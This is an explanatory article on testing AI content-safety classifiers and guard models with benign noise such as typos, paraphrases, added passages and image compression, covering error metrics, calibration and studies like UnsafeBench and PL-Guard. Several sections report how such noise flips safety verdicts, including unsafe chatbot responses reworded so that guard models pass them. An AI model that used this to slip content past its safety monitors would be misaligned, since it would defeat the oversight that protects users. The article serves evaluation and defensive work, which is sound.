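# Testing content-safety classifiers with benign noise and imbalanced data

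## What content-safety classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A content-safety classifier is a model that labels a text, image or conversation as safe or unsafe. Social networks run these classifiers on posts, and chatbot companies run them on what users type and what the chatbot writes back. Depending on the label, the system lets the item through, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer. Developers mostly test classifiers on clean items, but real users misspell words, paste in long irrelevant passages and upload badly compressed pictures. Some researchers therefore add such harmless noise to the test items and record how the errors change. The apparent damage depends a good deal on how they count errors, because harmful items are usually rare.

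### The kinds of classifier

Many developers use a classifier through an online moderation service, which takes a text or image and returns labels. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) lists OpenAI's Moderation service, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and the Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of comments. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 classifiers using only their labels, because some, including Microsoft's service and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, didn't provide the confidence values behind those labels.

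A guard model is a language model that developers have adapted to classify, and that sits before or after a chatbot. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known examples. The guard model receives the safety policy and the message, and its next word is the verdict, typically "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model produces a word it computes a raw score, z, for every word it might produce. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn two of these raw scores into a probability:

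p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the raw score for "unsafe" is 2 points higher than the one for "safe", the probability comes out at 0.88.

Image classifiers vary more in design. The baselines in *SafeVision* (2025) include a detector that counts an image as unsafe when its nudity score exceeds 0.5, a classifier with five separate categories of unsafe content, and a weapon detector that flags any image containing a weapon. Microsoft's image service returns a severity score for each of four categories rather than a probability that the image is unsafe. Quality varies too. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images, and three candidate classifiers agreed with the human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of them.

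A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text, instead of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies the activations at each word or word fragment by a learned set of weights, averages the results over the whole text and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so only the probe adds computation, and the best probes in the study needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of asking a second language model. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

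### From score to verdict

All of these designs produce a score, even if the customer never sees it, and flag items that score above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is a common default, but not necessarily the right choice. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They also tried a system with two thresholds, in which the probe decides cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model judges the uncertain cases in between.

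Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. Harmful and harmless requests can have overlapping scores, particularly when they concern the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an incident. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes on matched pairs like these, points out that lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests can then block more harmless ones. A classifier's operating point is the threshold it runs at and the two error rates that result.

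### Counting the errors

A verdict has four possible outcomes. The classifier can flag an unsafe item (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative), and it can pass a safe item (a true negative) or flag it (a false positive). For a real example, take Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They put about 6,000 prompts to seven chatbots and had a language model judge whether each answer went along with a harmful request. They then trained several classifiers on most of the pairs and tested them on the remaining 6,998. Their best classifier was a version of Llama Guard 3, and the published rates imply these counts:

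| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 218 | 31 | 249 |
| Safe | 73 | 6,676 | 6,749 |
| Total | 291 | 6,707 | 6,998 |

The usual rates are all fractions of this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 6,894 of 6,998, or 98.5%.
- Unsafe recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags: 218 of 249, or 87.6%. The other 12.4% is the false negative rate (FNR).
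- Safe recall, or the true negative rate (TNR), is the share of safe items that it passes: 6,676 of 6,749, or 98.9%. The other 1.1% is the false positive rate (FPR).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe: 218 of 291, or 74.9%.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly unsafe: 249 of 6,998, or 3.6%.

Two combined metrics are also common. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and unsafe recall (0.807 here), and balanced accuracy is the plain average of unsafe recall and safe recall (93.2%).

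These rates are easy to mistake for one another. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at about one in ten of the items removed, and at less than one in a thousand of all items posted. Both figures count the same mistakes, but the first is one minus precision, while the second is close to a false positive rate because nearly everything people post is safe.

Reporting FNR and FPR together shows both kinds of error. *TRACE* (2026) reports both for 18 guard models. On chatbots' final responses, the most balanced model, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.60% of the unsafe responses and flagged 14.76% of the safe ones.

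Calculating any of these rates means treating the test labels as correct, but people disagree about labels. Mishra and colleagues had two annotators check the same 1,050 pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked only 103. A difference of a point or two between classifiers may therefore be due more to who labeled the data than to the classifiers themselves.

### The ROC curve, AUC and calibration

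The rates above apply to a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots unsafe recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds, from one where the classifier flags nothing to one where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot as the probability that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

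Suppose three unsafe items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The unsafe item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe item, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Now suppose that noise halves every score. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier now catches none of the unsafe items, when before it caught two. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks items, but users experience its verdicts at a particular threshold. AUC also does not depend on prevalence, and computing a full curve requires scores, so nobody can do it for a service that returns only verdicts.

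Calibration is a separate property: how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a guard model gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence, about 95 should be correct. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the N verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence within each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by the number of verdicts n_m that it holds:

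ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

If half of a model's verdicts have 95% confidence but are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 70% confidence and are right 70% of the time, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 7.5%.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 data sets in 2024 and found them overconfident. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Even the lowest average expected calibration errors (ECE), 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' responses, were above the 10% that the researchers treat as a sign of poor calibration. These are older models, but the result is a reason not to read a score of 0.97 as a 97% chance unless somebody has checked the model's calibration. A high score on clean text also does not guarantee that the verdict will stay the same when noise changes the text slightly.

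### What makes noise benign

A perturbation is any change to the input. It is benign if the correct label stays the same and nobody chose the change to fool the classifier. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) offers a workable test for the first condition: a human reader should take the clean and altered messages to express the same intent. The second condition separates this subject from research on attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes tests with common noise, which measure average performance over changes that occur in ordinary life, from adversarial tests, which search for the worst case.

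Typing errors are the most familiar kind of benign noise. David and colleagues study letters replaced by neighbouring keys, missing or wrong punctuation, and stray capitals. They cite a 2024 finding that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typographical or grammatical errors. Scanned documents can contain other errors, such as when the software reads "rn" as "m".

Rewording changes more of the text but can leave its meaning intact. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard model that scores the safety of responses, with 1 as fully safe. It gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." Both are refusals, but at a threshold of 0.5 the second counts as unsafe.

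Noise can also be text added around a message that itself stays unchanged. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful questions changed the verdicts of five guard models in 10.9% of cases on average.

Compression is the everyday example for images. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) picks JPEG compression as the most realistic of 15 standard image corruptions, and leaves out motion blur and zoom blur because they may change what the picture means. Random pixel noise, like that produced by cameras in poor light, is another common choice, partly because testers can increase it in steps. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) does this with NudeNet, a nudity detector. As the stated noise level rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15,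 the detector's confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.68, 0.51 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, an image with those scores would be flagged at every noise level except 0.15.

### Why the data are imbalanced

Most requests to chatbots are harmless, and most social media posts break no rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reported that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events.

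If five in 10,000 messages are unsafe, a random sample of that size would contain far too few unsafe messages to measure unsafe recall. Builders of data sets therefore add unsafe items on purpose. Chu and colleagues started from 21,012 distinct prompts to a Taiwanese chatbot and used automatic scores to pick 930 for human review, of which 48 were labelled unsafe. They added posts from a discussion board and machine-written examples until the unsafe share reached 7.18%, roughly that of an established data set of chatbot conversations. Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, oversampled heated forum threads and still got an unsafe share of only 6.15%. The share can be much higher in training data, as in *DT-Guard* (2026), whose guard model was trained on data that were 39% unsafe, 55% safe and the rest borderline. A classifier's precision on a mixture like that will be higher than its precision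 on real traffic, where unsafe messages are much rarer.

Accuracy is also misleading when unsafe responses are rare. In the test set behind the table, a program that labeled every response safe would be right 96.4% of the time. Llama Guard 3 without the extra training caught 111 of the 249 unsafe responses but also flagged more than 500 safe ones, so its accuracy was only about 90.5%.

If typos made the trained version miss 62 unsafe responses instead of 31, while its verdicts on safe responses stayed the same, accuracy would fall only from 98.5% to 98.1%, but unsafe recall would fall from 87.6% to 75.1%. Anyone who tests a classifier with noise therefore has to decide which number to report, as well as what noise to add and how much.

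## The case for measuring accuracy at rising noise levels

A tester who is unsure how much noise to add can try several amounts, adding progressively more to every item in a labelled test set and plotting the classifier's performance at each level. The curve starts with the score on clean items, but two classifiers with the same clean score may perform very differently as noise increases. One might hold steady until a fifth of the words contain typos, while the other starts missing unsafe messages when one word in twenty does. A company that knows roughly how messy its users' messages are can use the curve to estimate how well the classifier will perform on them, and how much messier they could get before it started to fail.

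Noise can also change which model is most accurate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares two models, Laya and Jev, that sort short user requests into fixed categories. On clean English requests, a version of Laya fine-tuned on clean examples was 1.2 points more accurate than Jev. Under the heaviest mixture of typos and other noise, Jev led by 2.7 points. These models don't judge harmful content, but a company that chooses a guard model by its accuracy on clean text runs the same risk of picking the worse one for noisy text.

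### Drawing the curve

The tester first chooses the kinds of noise and plots a separate curve for each, because a model can cope with one kind and not another. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests language models on altered prompts, found that changes to the surface of the text lowered scores the most, while rewording by another language model had little effect and occasionally raised them. Claude Opus 4.5's scores fell about as much as those of open-weight models under some of the changes, so scale alone had not solved the problem.

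For typos, the noise level is often a share of words, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used 5%, 10% and 20%. For filler, it can be a length, as in *LongGuard* (2026), which reports the recall of 15 guard models on unsafe and safe content at five lengths. The clean set is level zero. The top level should leave the content recognisable, or the label may no longer be right. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of image models, left out the harshest of five standard levels because it often hid the object in the picture.

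The tester perturbs the same items at every noise level and keeps their labels. If each level used different items, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the items were harder.

The threshold has to stay where it was for the clean set, because a deployed classifier normally runs at one threshold however noisy the message is. Choosing a new threshold at each noise level would make the results look better. In the earlier example, where noise halved every score, a tester who also halved the threshold would get the same verdicts as before and report no loss.

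Typos land in random places, so a second noisy copy of the test set will give a slightly different score. The tester therefore makes several copies at each level and plots their average and spread. For a safety classifier it is better to plot unsafe recall and safe recall as separate lines, since plain accuracy can stay nearly flat while the classifier misses more and more of the rare unsafe items. Invented figures for a guard model might look like this:

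| Words with typos | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall | 90% | 89% | 87% | 70% | 41% |
| Safe recall | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

This model's unsafe recall falls by 3 points between clean text and 10% noise, then by another 17 points between 10% and 20%. A tester who tried only clean text and 5% noise would have seen no cause for concern.

### ImageNet-C and CharacterBERT

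The best-known version of this test comes from image recognition. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Each was applied at five levels of severity, which produced 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Where they could, they also varied the corruption within a level, so that no two images have the same fog. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the aim was to measure a network's performance on unfamiliar noise.

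The quantity they wanted to estimate is the average chance of a correct answer over the corruptions that occur in practice:

corruption robustness = E over c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, c a randomly chosen corruption and f the network. To compare networks they used error rates instead. Write E(f, c, s) for the error rate of network f under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is the network's total over the five levels, divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick:

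CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

Dividing by AlexNet's error rates adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does, and without the division the hard corruptions would dominate the average. In an invented example, if a network's error rates under fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the network's corruption error for fog is 250/350, or 71%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage.

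Some networks did better than others on clean images but worse on corrupted ones. VGG-19 had a lower error rate than ResNet-18 on clean images (27.6% against 30.2%) but a higher mean corruption error (88.9% against 84.7%). SqueezeNet was slightly better than AlexNet on clean images and slightly worse on corrupted ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rate at every level before dividing. This version measures how much corruption raises a network's error rate. By this measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the newer ResNet networks. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images largely because they made fewer errors in general.

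A year later El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, plotted the same kind of curve for typos. BERT, a language model widely used at the time, splits a word outside its vocabulary into fragments from that vocabulary, so "paracetamol" becomes "para", "ce", "tam" and "ol". A typo can produce quite different fragments. CharacterBERT builds its representation of a word from its characters, so a single wrong letter should be less disruptive.

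El Boukkouri and colleagues compared CharacterBERT with BERT on deciding whether one medical sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a noise level of 40%, each word had a 40% chance of being misspelled by adding, removing or replacing one character or swapping two neighbouring ones. The models were less than one point of F1 apart on clean text, but CharacterBERT was about five points ahead at 40% noise. When the training data also contained typos, both models handled noise better and CharacterBERT stayed ahead. These models are old, but the comparison is a good example of why to test at rising noise levels, because the clean test showed almost no difference between them.

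### Two meanings of "robust accuracy"

Researchers often summarise a noise test with a number called robust accuracy, but they define it in different ways. Some compute performance on all the noisy items. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), for instance, uses the term for the F1 score on the whole perturbed test set. Others take only the items the classifier got right before noise was added and compute the share it still gets right.

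*RobustBench* (2020) concerns worst-case changes rather than ordinary noise. It also divides by all the items, but counts an item as correct only if the classifier is right under every allowed change, so its figures are not comparable with either of the other two.

Invented results for three classifiers on 1,000 items show how far the first two meanings can diverge:

| Classifier | Right on clean items | Of these, still right with noise | Wrong on clean items, right with noise | Accuracy on all noisy items | Share of correct verdicts kept |
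|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 810 | 20 | 83% | 90% |
| B | 600 | 588 | 12 | 60% | 98% |
| C | 600 | 540 | 100 | 64% | 90% |

A simple formula connects the two. If a is clean accuracy, k is the share of correct verdicts that the classifier keeps, and g is the share of wrong verdicts that noise happens to put right, then

accuracy on all noisy items = a × k + (1 − a) × g

Classifier B keeps the largest share of its correct verdicts, but it is a worse choice than A because it misclassifies 40% of the items with or without noise. A classifier that labels everything safe would be even worse, yet it would keep 100% of its correct verdicts.

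Noise raises Classifier C's accuracy from 60% to 64%, although it also makes one in ten of its correct verdicts wrong. Real classifiers can improve under noise too. *LionGuard 2* (2025) tests moderation systems on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, with random changes to capitals, punctuation and spelling. With these changes, the F1 score of the first LionGuard rose from 58.4 to 64.2, while the new classifier's fell from 87.1 to 85.6 and that of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The rise is a poor reason to call the old classifier the most robust of the three, because its score with noise was still more than 20 points below its successor's.

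Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about images, with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels. They separately analysed the questions each model had originally answered correctly. Mild corruption sometimes raised overall accuracy while the models became less reliable on those questions. The team chose questions whose answers change under corruption, so such cases are probably less common in an ordinary test set. Still, accuracy that stays flat or rises as noise increases does not prove that the noise is harmless.

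A third summary divides accuracy on noisy items by accuracy on clean ones. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses this ratio but compares only models with similar clean accuracy, because a model giving random answers would score a perfect 1. The same precaution makes sense for the share of correct verdicts kept under noise. Performance on all noisy items is more useful to a company deciding whether to deploy a classifier, because wrong verdicts harm its users whether or not noise caused them. The share kept is more useful to a developer who wants to isolate the effect of the noise.

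### UnsafeBench

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) applied the second meaning to image safety classifiers in *UnsafeBench*. They labelled 10,146 usable images from a large web collection and a gallery of AI-generated pictures, 6,098 as safe and 4,048 as unsafe. The unsafe images covered 11 categories, including violence, hate and sexual content. Agreement between the labellers was only moderate.

Qu and colleagues then tested seven classifiers with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a small random amount. For each classifier and each source of images, they drew 500 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, added the noise and counted how many it still labelled correctly. They did this three times and averaged:

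| Classifier | Web images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SD_Filter | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| NudeNet | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 99.9% |

They also fine-tuned LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, on their own data. The fine-tuned version kept 98.6% of its correct verdicts on the UnsafeBench test images and 96.6% on a separate set of AI-generated images.

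These numbers look excellent, but they cover only one very low noise level. The limit was 0.01, so on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no pixel changed by more than about a hundredth of its range. Most people would not notice the difference. The test shows that tiny random changes rarely disrupt these classifiers, but it does not show at what noise level they would begin to fail.

NudeNet's perfect score on the noise test is also little evidence that its verdicts are right, because the test excluded every image that NudeNet had already misclassified. On clean images, its F1 score for sexual content was 0.624, the lowest of the seven classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested on that category.

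LLaVA's result is harder to interpret. The model outputs sentences, and a second model converts each response into a verdict. If LLaVA's responses vary between runs, some verdicts would change even without noise. Running the clean images twice would show how much of the loss (5.5% on web images and 4.1% on AI-generated ones) is due to the noise.

### PL-Guard

In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) compared a larger range of guard models on Polish text. Their test set has 900 questions and chatbot answers, with 50 for each of 14 kinds of hazard and 200 safe ones. They made one noisy copy of the set by applying a random number of edits, from 1 to 20, to each text. The edits were keyboard typos, scanning errors, missing Polish accents, and characters added, deleted, swapped or replaced. They call the noisy set adversarial, but the edits are random and meant to resemble mistakes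 in ordinary text.

Krasnodębska and colleagues scored the verdicts with macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one with "unsafe" as the class to find and one with "safe". A model that labelled everything unsafe would score 0.438 on this test set, which is a rough baseline for poor performance. The table shows the GPT models' scores when the prompt included definitions of the hazards. It shows the scores of the models they trained themselves with their smallest training set (6,487 hand-labelled Polish texts) and their largest, which adds over 140,000 texts from two other collections.

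| Model | Clean | Noisy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.689 | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.852 | 0.769 | −0.083 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.827 | 0.506 | −0.321 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.859 | 0.803 | −0.056 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.745 | 0.665 | −0.080 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 | −0.057 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | −0.042 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 | −0.091 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 | −0.087 |
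| Llama Guard 3, smallest training set | 0.889 | 0.782 | −0.107 |
| Llama Guard 3, largest training set | 0.938 | 0.814 | −0.124 |
| PLLuM, smallest training set | 0.815 | 0.721 | −0.094 |
| PLLuM, largest training set | 0.929 | 0.748 | −0.181 |
| HerBERT, smallest training set | 0.927 | 0.913 | −0.014 |
| HerBERT, largest training set | 0.935 | 0.879 | −0.056 |

Llama Guard 3 with the largest training set has the best score on clean text, but with noise its score falls to 0.814. That is about 0.1 below the score of HerBERT, a much smaller BERT-style Polish model trained only on the hand-labelled texts. More training data raised HerBERT's score by 0.008 on clean text but lowered it by 0.034 on noisy text, so a developer who looked only at clean scores would have kept adding data.

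GPT-4.1 did worst. Its score with noise, 0.506, was not far above the 0.438 it would have got by calling everything unsafe, and its scores fell similarly with the two other prompts that Krasnodębska and colleagues tried. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini lost only 0.083. GPT-4.1-nano improved slightly, but from a low starting point.

PL-Guard is good evidence that models with similar clean scores can differ a lot under noise, but much weaker evidence about where each model begins to fail, because it scores texts with one edit together with texts with 20. Sorting the results by number of edits would give a rough curve of accuracy against noise, but each point would rest on only about 45 texts. The edits also vary in size, since removing the accents counts as one edit but can change a whole text.

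It is also unclear whether the labels still fit the noisy texts. To check that the noise had preserved the meaning, Krasnodębska and colleagues compared the clean and noisy texts using HerBERT's own representations, and found an average similarity of 97.6%. But a model that barely reacts to typos would produce high similarity scores whether or not a human reader could still follow the text.

### Averages, single levels and single draws

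Critics of noise tests can fairly object that researchers often combine the results into one number, which hides how accuracy changes as noise rises. ImageNet-C tests five levels, but the mean corruption error adds up the error rates across them. In the fog example, the error rates of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% add up to 250, which gives a corruption error of 71%. A network with error rates of 20%, 25%, 35%, 75% and 95% would get the same score, even though it is better in light fog and nearly useless in thick fog.

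*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports that a crop-disease classifier was right on 99.57% of clean images and that JPEG compression lowered its accuracy by an average of 7.72 points over five levels. Accuracy stayed above 95% through the fourth level, then dropped to 67.81% at the fifth, which accounts for about four fifths of the total loss. With random pixel noise, the sharp drop came earlier, from 97.11% at the second level to 67.33% at the third. The averages don't show that either kind of distortion has little effect on accuracy for a user whose images never go beyond the second level.

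This objection applies to the summary rather than the test, and publishing the score at every noise level resolves it. If a single number is necessary, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) discusses two candidates. The area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size is another kind of average and has the same weakness. A minimum acceptable performance is more useful, because the tester can then report the highest noise level at which the classifier still meets it. For example, if an operator required unsafe recall of at least 80%, the guard model in the invented typo table would pass at 10% noise and fail at 20%.

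Testing at a full set of levels can still mislead if the levels are badly chosen. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured the distortion at each ImageNet-C level and found the steps uneven, so an average over levels gives more weight to the parts of the range where the levels are closest together. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the five preset levels. It spreads its test images over the whole range instead and fits a smooth curve to the results.

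Performance also doesn't always fall steadily as noise rises. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, a mild "frosted glass" blur lowered performance on one benchmark by 8.1 points. That was a larger drop than most other corruptions caused at high severity, and sometimes larger than the drop from a stronger version of the same blur. A tester who assumed lower levels were easier and ran only the highest would miss this.

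The last difficulty is that a change in ranking may be due to chance. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions of a guardrail that compares each message with stored examples. On clean text, the version with 300 condensed reference points had an AUC of 0.958 and the version with the full set had 0.955. With noise, the AUCs were 0.881 and 0.884. The order changed, but the gap is tiny and comes from one random draw of the noise at one level, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the two versions as comparable, which seems right. Their paper also revises a claim about noise from an earlier version, which they had made before repeating the measurements.

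The effect of a second draw would depend mostly on the size of the test set. *VarBench* (2024) redrew the numbers in a set of mathematics problems five times, and the standard deviation of the models' scores was only about 0.4 to 1.1 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when models repeated small tests, two of which had 30 and 40 questions. The randomness in the 2025 study came from the models' own answers rather than from noise in the questions, but test size affects the spread of scores in the same way.

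Suppose a model gets 85% of PL-Guard's 900 noisy texts right, and each text's edits are independent of the others. The standard deviation of its accuracy between random draws of the noise is then at most the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 900, or 1.2 points. Safe recall depends on only 200 texts, so its limit at the same success rate is 2.5 points. GPT-4.1's drop is far too large to be due to the random draw, but HerBERT's loss of 0.014 is small enough that it might have doubled or disappeared with another noisy copy.

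Redrawing the typos takes little effort. *SwordBench* ran its corruption tests with five random seeds, and *LionGuard 2* made five noisy copies of each text. Averaging five draws would cut PL-Guard's 1.2 points to about 0.5, but it would not make up for a small test set, because the estimate of safe recall would still depend on the same 200 safe texts.

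## The case for measuring whether verdicts stay the same

The noise tests described so far need labelled items, and labels are expensive and often disputed. A tester can do without labels by checking whether the classifier's verdicts stay the same when messages are reworded. If rewording a message doesn't change its meaning, the correct verdict doesn't change either, so a sound classifier should give both versions the same verdict. The tester can count how often the verdicts differ without knowing which ones are right.

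The approach comes from software engineering, where testers call it metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied it to language-processing models as the "invariance test", in which testers make a change that should preserve the label, such as adding typos, and check that the prediction stays the same.

A company can test whether verdicts stay the same on its own recent traffic, which may look quite different from any labelled benchmark. The test also works on a moderation service that returns only verdicts. It avoids some arguments about where to draw the line, because two people who disagree about whether a joke is hateful can still agree that two wordings of it deserve the same verdict. Consistency is also a matter of fairness, since users who ask the same thing in different words can reasonably expect the same treatment.

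Each disagreement also proves that the classifier made a mistake, because with two possible verdicts and one correct label, exactly one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong. If the verdict changes on a share f of the items, the error rates on the original and altered versions therefore add up to at least f. For example, a classifier that changes its verdict on 24% of items has an average error rate of at least 12% over the two versions. The tester can calculate this without any labels. This holds only if the rewording kept the meaning, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that a paraphrase or even a misspelling can change the meaning by accident.

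Counting changed verdicts can also reveal instability that accuracy doesn't show. In the earlier invented example, Classifier C became slightly more accurate under noise, but 160 of its 1,000 verdicts changed.

### Counting flips

A flip is a change of verdict between an item and an altered version of it. Researchers use the term label flip rate for several different quantities:

- The per-pair rate compares each altered version with its original and divides the number of flips by the number of pairs.
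- The per-set rate uses several altered versions of each item and gives the share of items for which at least one version flips.
- Directional rates count flips from unsafe to safe separately from flips from safe to unsafe.

The per-set rate depends heavily on the size of the set. If each of n variants flips independently with probability p, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, it grows like this:

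| Variants per item | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items with at least one flip | 5% | 23% | 40% | 54% | 79% |

Real flips are not independent, because items that score close to the threshold flip easily and others hardly ever do. If a classifier changes 5% of individual verdicts and flips are independent, about 54% of sets of 15 variants will contain at least one flip. If the 5% instead comes from a tenth of the items flipping half the time while the rest never flip, only about 10% of sets will. The per-pair rate, which is 5% in both cases, is closer to what a single user experiences, while the per-set rate shows how many items have an unstable verdict. Neither rate can replace the other, and a per-set rate is hard to interpret without the number of variants.

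### Rewording chatbot responses

Pinneri and Louizos, whose guard model gave such different scores to two refusals, used the per-set rate. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-written data set for detecting implicit hate speech. It then rephrased each answer, under instructions to keep the meaning and tone, and discarded the versions it judged to differ in meaning. Six guard models scored the remaining answers on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the threshold at 0.5.

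Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into three bands by score. The table gives the percentage of originals in each band for which at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 83 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75 | 77 | 0.80 |
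| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60 | 24 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36 | 49 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39 | 50 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53 | 51 | 0.49 |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, since a small change in score can move a response across the threshold. It is more troubling that a third to three quarters of the confidently unsafe responses had at least one paraphrase that scored as safe. Confidently safe responses almost never flipped.

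Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many responses each band holds, so it is hard to judge how serious this is. Three of the rates in the unsafe band are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which would be unlikely if the bands held hundreds of responses each. If the 60% for Granite Guardian were three responses out of five, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

The missing counts also affect the headline result. Pinneri and Louizos average the three bands with equal weight, which gives Llama Guard 3 8B a flip rate of 44.53%. They also report that 59.09% of the responses this model first classified as unsafe had a flip, compared with 0.54% of those it first classified as safe. In a hypothetical mixture where 95% of responses were first classified as safe, only about 3.5% of all responses would have a flip. The equal-weight average is a poor guide to how often a typical response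 is affected.

Some of the flips may also be justified, because the Qwen judge may have accepted paraphrases with a milder meaning, which might deserve a milder verdict. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were close enough in meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos counted only verdicts given with at least 98% confidence, that share rose to 92%, but the judge then identified just 6.5% of the truly equivalent pairs.

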